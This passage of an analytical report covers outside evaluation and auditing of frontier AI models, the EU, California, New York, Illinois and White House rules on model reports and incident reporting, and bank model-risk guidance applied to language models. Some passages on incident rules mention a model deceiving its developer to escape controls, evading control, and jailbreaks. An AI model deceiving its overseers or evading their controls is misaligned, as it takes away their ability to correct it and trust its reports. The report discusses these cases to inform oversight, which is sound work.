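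METR handled the problem about as well as the terms allowed. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. Anthropic also let METR publish an unfavourable finding about the company's report. But the right to redact any non-public information is broader than the September letter would permit. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

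Other METR reviews had different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication but did not, and it redacted nothing. The right to veto still matters because the public would never learn of a blocked review. The reviewers disclosed the terms and expected later work to have different ones.

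An examiner's earlier findings can also show where to look next. In May, METR criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. By November, METR thought this was probably happening.

### Money, secrecy and scarce expertise

An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to keep that company happy. METR avoids the most obvious form of this problem by relying on donations and refusing payment, though it accepts free tokens and access from developers. Access also matters to evaluators because they have much less to publish without it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose financial relationships, use standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and have staff wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. They also want other ways of paying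 auditors. Paying them from a common fund, and having someone other than the developer choose them, would probably do more than disclosure.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company. Accenture, a consulting firm, announced a multi-year commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. It would therefore have difficulty meeting the September letter's condition on other significant business, though it may still do careful work.

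A narrow scope can mislead readers even when the evaluator is independent. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the final version worked. The institute's attacks on the earlier configuration still exposed weaknesses, and a delay for more testing has drawbacks, but neither point supports a claim about the safeguards that users actually got. The developer should either arrange another test or leave the institute's name out of that claim.

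An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target, and METR (2026) reported two security incidents this year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. Such incidents give developers a fair reason to limit what they send to evaluators, but a weaker reason to stop evaluators from reading the material on the company's own computers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes such an arrangement, with company equipment and office space.

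Secrecy from the public is harder to fix. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should see the unredacted METR report. A second evaluator could also study the same confidential evidence and publish whether it agrees. Readers would still have to trust somebody, but not just one team chosen by the company.

The shortage of qualified people may be the biggest practical obstacle. METR's assessment of one question at one company took roughly half a person-year. At that rate, examining five questions at six companies twice a year would occupy more than 30 specialists full time. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. She is right, although her company was in early discussions with Anthropic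 about becoming an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation for auditors, a body to oversee them, and consortia that pool several organisations' skills.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that the field is ready for auditing. She argues that companies seldom make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. An auditor who certified a claim about that risk would be endorsing a guess. Cotra's argument is convincing for that kind of risk, and publishing the evidence for other researchers to dispute would be more useful than an auditor's opinion.

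Many claims in a model report, however, are much simpler. An ordinary auditor with some technical help can check which version a company tested, when it set its threshold, how many runs it discarded and whether it counted its survey answers correctly. Giving ordinary auditors that work would free the few specialists for the questions that need them.

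## What frontier AI laws and agreements require

The fictional developer hired its auditor because its board wanted an outside opinion. No frontier AI law required the audit, because these laws cover only the largest models and version 1.3 is small. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10²⁶ and put most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The White House has a voluntary agreement with six companies.

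| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary way to comply with binding law | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Voluntary |
| What to write | Framework and Model Report | Framework and transparency report | Framework and transparency report | Framework and transparency report | Roadmap for safety controls |
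| Detail on tests | Methods, results and sample outputs | Summaries | Summaries | Machine-readable summaries | Not specified |
| Main reader | The EU's AI Office | The public | The public | The public | Not specified |
| Who checks | AI Office, usually with outside evaluators | Attorney General, if he sues | State office; Attorney General, if she sues | Independent auditor every year; Attorney General, if he sues | External auditor and board committee |
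| When | By release | By release | By release | By release; audit yearly | December 2026 and January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | None |

### The EU's Model Report

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires the most complete records. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show its compliance in some other way. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that covers evaluations.

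Under that chapter, the developer gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model, or up to 15 working days later if it provides an interim report first. In the report, the developer explains why it judged the risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. These conditions resemble the expiry conditions in a good limitations statement.

The report also gives the results of each relevant evaluation and describes the tasks, scoring and elicitation. Where possible, it compares the scores with human baselines and with other versions of the model. The developer must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples would have a 97% chance of including a refusal if the model refused half the questions, but only about a 10% chance of including a fault that affected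 2% of the answers.

Appendix 3 of the chapter sets three requirements for the evaluations themselves:

- Internal validity: the result is true within the test and does not come from a fault in the method, such as leaked questions or a bad grader.
- External validity: the result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
- Reproducibility: other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

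These cover most of the distortions that evaluators know about, but the appendix sets no number of runs, token budget or acceptable error rate for graders. The AI Office therefore has to decide case by case whether an evaluation was rigorous enough. Developers must also use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they searched early and found nobody qualified.

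The public sees much less than the AI Office. Developers publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive details.

The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. For a hypothetical developer with worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million (3% of turnover), compared with the $1 million an American state could claim for a first violation.

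### Three state laws with one template

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) was the first state frontier AI law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois adopted the same core template. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk. The laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

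The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Much of the report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of "assessments of catastrophic risks from the frontier model", "the results of those assessments" and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A system card that includes these summaries meets the requirement. California's law does not require developers to report the harness, the budget, the number of attempts or the uncertainty.

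The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same words for the transparency report, but requires the framework to describe the developer's practices "in detail". The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing, and to keep those records for five years after the model's deployment ended. The governor negotiated a replacement and signed it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement does not include these record-keeping requirements.

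The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires the summaries to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims", but it does not name a format. Without a common format, a supervisor may receive files from different companies that software can read but not compare. The voluntary formats for evaluation records could fill this gap.

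All three laws require large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they arrange another reasonable schedule. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from published documents, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the redacted information for five years.

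The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's statement about how much AI was speeding up its research was accurate but left readers with the wrong impression, and this rule would be hard to apply to a statement like that.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require third-party audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California legislators removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030, among other provisions, from SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois enacted its law despite the Trump administration's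 strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers.

From 1 January 2028, a large developer must retain an auditor every year. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including a history of hiring staff or contractors with "technical expertise in the safety of frontier models". The law doesn't expressly require those experts to work on the audit, although a firm that left them out might struggle to show its competence.

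Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the results. The Act does not define "financial interest". Shares would clearly count, but a large consulting contract might not, so the rule may be weaker than the independence conditions that evaluators have proposed.

The audit must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Frontier AI has no agreed auditing standards yet, so the first auditors will have to explain which criteria they used.

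The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company published. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor must report whether the company "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The report must also list the audit staff, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe the method. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy and sends the redacted copy to the state, so state officials may know little more than the public.

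The more serious weakness is that the auditor checks only whether the company published the required documents and followed its own framework. One poor test might satisfy a promise of "appropriate cyber testing", whereas a company that promised 50 attempts on each of 20 networks would deviate from its framework by stopping at 49. The audit therefore gives the company a reason to promise less. It is still useful, because an outsider now has a good chance of noticing if the company ignores its framework.

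The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two Californian measures from 2026. SB 813 covers standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones. California will not require frontier developers to hire these auditors, whereas Illinois requires developers to hire auditors but has no register. The coalition is an advocacy group and testified at hearings on both Californian measures.

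### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The EU Code's deadlines depend on the type of harm and run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The state laws instead set one deadline for all "critical safety incidents", a term they define narrowly.

| Event | EU Code | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if it amounts to a catastrophe | 72 hours, if it amounts to a catastrophe |
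| Theft of model weights | 5 days | 15 days, if it leads to death or injury | 72 hours, if it leads to death or injury |
| Death | 10 days | 15 days, if it follows from loss of control, stolen weights or a catastrophe | 72 hours, on the same conditions |
| Model deceives its developer to escape controls | No separate deadline | 15 days, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 72 hours, on the same condition |

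All three states set a shorter deadline for emergencies. A developer that learns that such an incident is about to put people's lives at risk, or could soon injure them seriously, must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The state laws don't require companies to report a model's deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. This is sensible, since companies would otherwise have a reason to avoid such tests. Deception during an ordinary coding test could still be reportable.

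The deadlines are short, but few events would trigger them. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the state laws would not require a report unless someone was hurt or the theft met another part of the definition of a reportable incident. The false murder tip that Anthropic took nine days to report to the Philadelphia police would probably not have required a report under these laws, because nobody was injured and the model did not deceive Anthropic to escape its controls.

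The public will learn about incidents mainly from annual summaries with the companies' names removed. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's is due a year later and Illinois's a year after that.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House released an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord between the government and AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies rather than regulating them. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord, but Microsoft and Amazon did not.

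The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on several, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

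A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The accord sets no deadline for finishing the audit, and the listed commitments do not include publishing the findings. Desai points out that the accord also does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire specialists for six months and another could hire a former business partner to read its policies for a week, and both could report having an external auditor. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", so a company that missed a deadline would risk only embarrassment and the government's displeasure.

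These pressures may be enough to get the six companies to hire auditors, since the deadline is close and the companies are easy to compare. They are less likely to produce rigorous audits, because outsiders may not see the terms on which the auditors are hired. The signatories could solve much of this by hiring auditors on terms that also meet Illinois's requirement, which most of them will probably face in 2028 anyway.

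Illinois law lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document, but only if that document requires independent audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires. A voluntary accord that does not define an auditor would almost certainly not qualify.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a draft federal bill, could change these duties more. It proposes audits by licensed "independent verification organizations", which would judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate as well as whether it had complied with the law. The draft counts precautions as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is far harder to judge than whether a company followed its own framework. It also defines critical safety incidents much more broadly, to include any unauthorised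 access to model weights and any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures. Read literally, this definition might include every successful jailbreak.

The draft has a section on the "federalization" of state laws on AI model development, so it could displace much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted. But it is a discussion draft from June with no bill number. In late October, the Transparency Coalition still described federal law as something auditors would "eventually" check.

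### One model report under five sets of rules

Suppose the fictional developer has grown. It now has annual revenue of $2 billion and has trained version 3 with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. In February 2027 it releases the model in the EU and all three states, with a 30-page model report in PDF form. (All details are invented.)

The report gives the release date, the languages, the intended uses and the other basic facts. Its one-paragraph summary of the cyber evaluation reports that version 3, without safeguards, took control of two of 20 simulated networks, which is below the danger threshold in the company's framework. It adds that an outside firm tested the model for four days. The report does not describe the harness, the token budget or the grader, and it has no error bars or sample outputs. The company deleted the run logs after a month.

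| Instrument | Would the report be enough? |
|---|---|
| EU Code | No. It lacks the methods, the sample outputs and a full justification for release. Without the logs, the company cannot supply more samples |
| California SB 53 | Probably. It has the basic facts and summarises the assessment, the result and the outside firm's role |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably, for the same reasons. The separate framework must be detailed |
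| Illinois SB 315 | Perhaps not. Software can't reliably extract results from a PDF, so the company should add a data file. The first audit comes in 2028 |
| White House accord | The report has no bearing on the listed commitments. If the company had signed, it might call the outside firm its external auditor |

The same paragraph could therefore comply with California law but be clearly inadequate under EU rules. It would not help a reader in either place judge whether a better harness would have taken over ten networks. If the company had kept the logs and written a few more pages about its methods, it would have come much closer to satisfying the AI Office. This would have cost very little compared with training the model.

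### How much a law should specify

The example is a strong argument for detailed definitions. When a statute requires a "summary", one company can write a sentence and another 15 pages, and a regulator can hardly penalise the first. Companies also benefit from knowing exactly what they must do. Auditors need precise criteria too, and may not get them if the law lets the company choose the tests, thresholds and precautions.

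The opposing argument is that tests become outdated faster than legislatures can amend laws. A statute fixing the budget for cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens would now require evaluators to understate what the best models can do. A test named in law would also be an obvious target for developers to train on. An early analysis of SB 53 from the California State Assembly said regulation "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure.

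*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes a dilemma for regulators. Acting before there is enough evidence may entrench bad policies, but waiting for it may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by letting companies design their own practices while they disclose evidence that can inform later rules. The plan is reasonable, but it depends on the quality of the disclosures, and summaries that leave out methods are a poor basis for rules.

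The laws' compute threshold shows the danger of fixed numbers. If a developer learned to use 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model as capable as those the laws cover, none of the three state laws would apply to that model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that California's Department of Technology can recommend a new definition, but the legislature has to adopt it.

Legislators are badly placed to choose a harness or a benchmark, and should leave those choices to standards that experts can revise. But they can safely require a developer to record which harness it used, how many attempts it made, what budget it set and which runs it excluded, because readers will need those facts whatever the test. New York could require these records without a new statute, because its office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". It could begin with the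 replication records that legislators approved in 2025.

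## What bank supervisors expect of model validation

Frontier AI laws mainly put duties on the companies that train models. Banks that use models also answer to banking supervisors. On 17 April 2026, three US agencies replaced their guidance on model risk management: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2, and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13.

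Regulators' new guidance on model risk replaces SR 11-7, which dates from 2011. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on complex models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under extreme stress, and too few people challenged the results. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* describes SR 11-7 as regulators' attempt to prevent a repeat.

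### Which models matter, and how much

Under the Federal Reserve's text, a model is a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. Simple arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules don't count. The old definition, in SR 11-7, was broader. It did not require a model to be complex, and it also covered methods based on "mathematical" theories, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

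Model risk is "the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models", which may result from decisions based on their output. To judge its size, a bank considers three things:

- Inherent risk comes from the model itself. It rises with the model's complexity, the number of assumptions and the weaknesses of the data.
- Exposure is how much the bank's decisions depend on the output. A bank can often measure it by the size of the portfolio affected.
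- Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. Models that help it meet regulations or manage financial risk generally count as riskier.

Exposure and purpose together determine a model's materiality, which the bank considers when it weighs the model's inherent risk. The table applies these terms to four tools at a hypothetical bank with $60 billion in assets.

| Tool | Covered by the guidance? | Materiality | Likely treatment |
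|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score for personal loans | Yes | High: it helps decide $4 billion of lending and manages credit risk | Full validation |
| Statistical forecast of branch visitors | Yes, if complex enough | Low: it helps managers plan shifts | Identify it and monitor its performance |
| Spreadsheet that calculates monthly repayments | No, because it is simple arithmetic | Not assessed under the guidance | The bank's ordinary controls |
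| Language model that drafts letters to borrowers | No, because it is generative AI | Not assessed under the guidance | The bank's own risk management practices |

Materiality can change while the model stays the same. If the bank began to use the visitor forecast to decide which branches to close, the forecast would need much closer scrutiny. The bank should also consider its models together. If the credit score and the model that sets reserves for bad loans rely on the same unemployment forecast, an error in that forecast will distort both.

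### Validating a credit score

The bank's credit score estimates the chance that an applicant for a personal loan will default within a year. (The bank's figures are all invented.) If the bank needs the score urgently, it can start using it before validation is finished, but it should warn the score's users about its limitations and add controls, such as a cap on loan size.

The first part of validation is conceptual soundness. Validators examine the design, including the choice of data, the assumptions and the developers' own tests. Suppose the developers trained the score on 100,000 loans from 2022 and 2023, all to borrowers who had passed the bank's old lending rules. If the bank now wants to lend to people those rules would have rejected, it has no data on how such borrowers repay. US unemployment was also low in those years, so the validators cannot tell from the data how well the score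 would work in a recession. They might approve the score only for applicants who pass the old rules, and record the recession problem as a limitation.

Some machine-learning scoring models are too complicated to check against a theory. For these, the guidance allows more practical methods, such as measuring how each input affects the score or comparing the model with others. If a simple model with five inputs predicts defaults almost as well, the bank has little reason to use the more complex one.

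The second part, outcomes analysis, compares the model's predictions with what happened. Before the score is used, the developers can test it on loans from 2024, which were not in its training data. Once the score has been in use long enough, the validators can check it against the bank's new loans.

| Risk band | Loans | Predicted default rate | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual default rate |
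|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 4,000 | 1% | 40 | 30 | 0.8% |
| Second | 3,000 | 3% | 90 | 80 | 2.7% |
| Third | 2,000 | 6% | 120 | 165 | 8.3% |
| Highest | 1,000 | 12% | 120 | 95 | 9.5% |
| Total | 10,000 | 3.7% | 370 | 370 | 3.7% |

The total is exactly right, and the score ranks borrowers fairly well. If the validators pick at random one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't, the defaulter is in the riskier band about 74% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

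However, the third band had 45 more defaults than the score predicted. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation for that band is only about 11, so chance is an unlikely explanation:

√(2,000 × 0.06 × 0.94) = 10.6

The bank has therefore been charging these borrowers too little interest for their risk, and everyone else too much. If competitors offer the overcharged customers cheaper loans, the bank will be left with more of the customers it undercharges.

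Under the guidance, a bank sets its own performance thresholds and considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding a model that misses them. The guidance doesn't specify a maximum acceptable error.

The third part is ongoing monitoring. Suppose the bank starts offering loans through a phone app, and the share of applicants in the highest risk band rises from 10% to 17% in a month. None of the new borrowers has had time to default, but they clearly differ from the old ones. The bank could use an overlay, a manual adjustment to the model's output, such as adding two percentage points to the predicted default rate of app customers until it has enough results to recalibrate the score.

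Monitoring also covers the limitations that validators found earlier. For example, nobody has tested the score in a recession, and someone should remember this if unemployment starts to rise. The bank needs to set alarm limits for all this monitoring, with the same trade-off between false alarms and slow detection that the retailer faced.

### Challenge, records and vendors

A validator's findings are useful only if the bank acts on them. Effective challenge therefore requires standing, as well as expertise and independence, throughout the model's life. A validator lacks that standing if she can only write memos and the head of lending can ignore them.

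Orrick notes that SR 11-7 described effective challenge in terms of incentives, competence and influence, and discussed separate reporting lines and pay in detail. Under the new guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This is reasonable because a separate department can still do poor work, but weak reviews may now be harder to spot, since examiners need much longer to judge rigour than to check an organisation chart. The new guidance still names conflicting incentives between developers and validators as something to manage.

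Where internal audit has a role, it generally checks whether these practices are rigorous and whether staff follow the bank's policies, but it does not repeat the validation.

The guidance describes a model inventory as common industry practice. The inventory covers every model in development or in use, in enough detail for the bank to understand the risk of each model and of all of them together. The section on documentation is two sentences long. It mentions continuity of operations, help with fixing models, and the tracking of recommendations, responses and exceptions, but it does not list what to write down. For the credit score, a sensible minimum would be whatever a new validator needs to reproduce the table of defaults, including the model version, the loans covered and the definition of default.

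Many banks buy models from vendors, who may refuse to reveal the code, data or method, but the principles still apply. The bank, or an outside party, should validate the product, learn what it can about the design and development data, and keep comparing the output with results. The bank can make this comparison even if the formula is secret, because the table of defaults requires only the scores and the bank's own loan records. The bank should also document and justify any customisation.

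Separate rules on suppliers may also change. The agencies proposed guidance on third-party risk in September, and OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) lists an extension of the comment period in November.

### A guide without enforceable standards

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks generally fall outside the guidance unless they have significant exposure to model risk because they use many or complex models or do more than traditional community banking. Orrick reports that the old threshold was $1 billion.

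The guidance sets no enforceable standards, even for the largest banks, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to comply with it. But a footnote says that the agencies may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) makes the distinction clearer by saying that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. A bank could therefore ignore the section on outcomes analysis without penalty, but supervisors could act if it lost a dangerous amount of money as a result.

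The new guidance is also much less specific. According to Orrick, it leaves out detailed passages on checking computer code, early warning measures and overrides, where staff depart from the model's result. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws the agency's 1997 guidance for examiners on credit-scoring models. Banks that treated the old text as a checklist gain flexibility, but an outside reader can assume less about what any one bank has done.

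### Generative AI outside the guidance

A third footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It adds that a bank should use its own risk management and governance practices to decide on controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. Other kinds of AI remain in scope, so a machine-learning credit score counts as a model.

The boundary is less clear when a bank combines a model that the guidance covers with one that it doesn't. Suppose a language model estimates applicants' regular income from their bank statements, and a credit-scoring model uses that estimate. The guidance covers only the scoring model, but the quality of that model's inputs is part of its inherent risk, so the validators have a good reason to test the income estimates anyway.

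In April the agencies promised that "in the near future" they would issue a request for information on model risk management, including banks' use of generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have done so. The OCC's list of bulletins contained no such request on 2 December.

On 4 November the OCC, acting alone, published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners, the officials who inspect banks. The agency now uses "super intelligence" for what US law calls artificial intelligence, following September's executive order. The OCC (2026) describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance covers the rest. The framework's 16 components include permitted use, testing, monitoring and independent challenge.

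Examiners may classify a system's risk by the possible consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. Its technical sophistication matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent allowed to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. This usefully corrects the April guidance, which would exclude both systems, the first because it follows fixed rules and the second because it is generative.

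*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the framework in more detail. Before deployment, a bank may document what a system is for, what it must not do, which data it can reach and when a person has to step in. Some principles of model risk management may be useful, with the frequency and independence of the work adapted to systems that change often or give different answers to the same question. Monitoring may cover rare, harmful events as well as average performance. But the framework sets no expectations for banks, so a bank that took all these steps still would not know whether it had done enough.

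State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that their umbrella group published its own questions, lists of documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Other supervisors have kept generative AI in scope. Britain's SS1/23, from the Prudential Regulation Authority, includes models with qualitative outputs in its definition of a model, so a language model that sorts complaints into categories could qualify. Canada's Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, includes AI and machine-learning methods in its definition.

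Singapore's guidelines are about AI rather than models in general. They apply to all financial institutions and cover all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Institutions can adapt their approach to their risks. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that they remain responsible for AI that other companies develop or run for them.

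| | US SR 26-2 | UK SS1/23 | Canada E-23 | Singapore AI guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issued | April 2026 | May 2023 | September 2025 | October 2026 |
| Start date | On issue | May 2024 | May 2027 | October 2027, in phases |
| Mainly for | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks with approval to use internal models for capital requirements | Federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers | All financial institutions |
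| Validation | Three parts; less emphasis on organisational structure | Independent validation is one of five principles | Independent review within a model's life cycle | Controls across the AI life cycle |
| Generative AI | Excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded | Included |

In Singapore, the requirements closest to validation start last. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists October 2027 for the requirements on oversight and risk management systems, and October 2028 for those on life-cycle controls and staff capability. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agentic AI would be useful. The central bank has not solved the problem of validating agents either,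 but its guidelines do cover them.

Because of these differences, a bank might have to treat a language model as a model in Toronto from May 2027, while its New York office leaves the same system out of its validation programme.

### Useful room or a gap

Some people in banking see the US exclusion as useful flexibility while the technology is changing, and the American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance for this reason. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that it is nearly impossible to validate generative AI tools fully before deployment, because vendors keep updating them and staff keep finding new uses for them. Delay can also be harmful. If a bank spends a year validating a tool that finds flaws in its software, those flaws stay open to attackers, who don't validate their own tools. The article maintains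 that banks must still act despite the exclusion, since other laws govern what they do with the output.

This is a strong argument against relying on a single validation before launch, but a weaker one against having criteria. A bank can retest a language model whenever the vendor changes it. It can also compare the model's output with actual outcomes without understanding how the model works, as it already does with credit scoring models that vendors keep secret.

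American Banker's earlier opinion article accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models, but criticises the agencies for removing it without a replacement. Examiners can still ask how a bank tests its AI and who challenges the results. The article raises particular concern about agents that pass work to one another, because one agent's error becomes the next one's input. Under SR 11-7 each model had a named owner, a validator and performance thresholds, but it is harder to say who is responsible for a chain of agents.

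The gap could also grow. Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) quotes the OCC as saying that banks may expand their use of generative and agentic AI for "material financial decisions". The same OCC report listed validation among the unsolved problems. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that some state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, is calmer. His *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) argues that examiners already have some tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

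Harker is probably right that examiners can act, but a bank needs to know beforehand what they will accept. Excluding generative AI was defensible in April, when the agencies expected to ask for evidence soon, but it is harder to defend in December, because they have issued no request for information and only one of the three has produced a framework. Britain and Canada have shown that supervisors can keep generative AI in scope without prescribing a particular test for it. For now, a US bank would be sensible to apply the three parts of validation to its important language models anyway. The footnote allows this, and the bank would then have evidence to show an examiner who asked whether its letters to borrowers quote the right interest rate.

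## Fitting language-model evaluations into a bank's validation file

Suppose the hypothetical bank with $60 billion in assets buys a language model to read customers' complaints. The model flags complaints that allege fraud, a breach of the law or serious hardship, which need escalation to a specialist team. (The vendor and all the figures are also invented.) The US guidance on model risk excludes generative AI, but the bank decides to validate the model in the usual way. Its validator opens a validation file, which holds the evidence for approving a model and the conditions of the approval. The vendor, which also trained the model, sends her its 60-page model report.

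### What a model report can supply

The table sets each element the validator needs beside the nearest part of an AI evaluation record.

| What the validator needs | Nearest part of an evaluation record | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: the decision the model will support | The claim, and the developer's list of intended uses | The bank's own use, and the cost of each kind of error |
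| Version identity: exactly what the bank will run | The system under test | The bank's prompt, settings and filters, and notice of changes |
| Conceptual soundness: why the design suits the job | The construct, and a general description of training | Training data, design choices and a comparison with a simpler method |
| Developer testing | The test protocol, validity checks and scores | Tests on complaints, and the model's individual answers |
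| Outcomes analysis: outputs compared with what happened | Scores against an answer key | Results from real use |
| Limitations | The limitations statement | The effect of each limitation on this use, and a control for it |
| Monitoring | The monitoring plan and expiry conditions | Alarm limits for this use, and a named person who acts on them |
| Independent challenge: critics who can force changes | Third-party tests or an external audit | Anyone with the standing to stop this bank from using the model |
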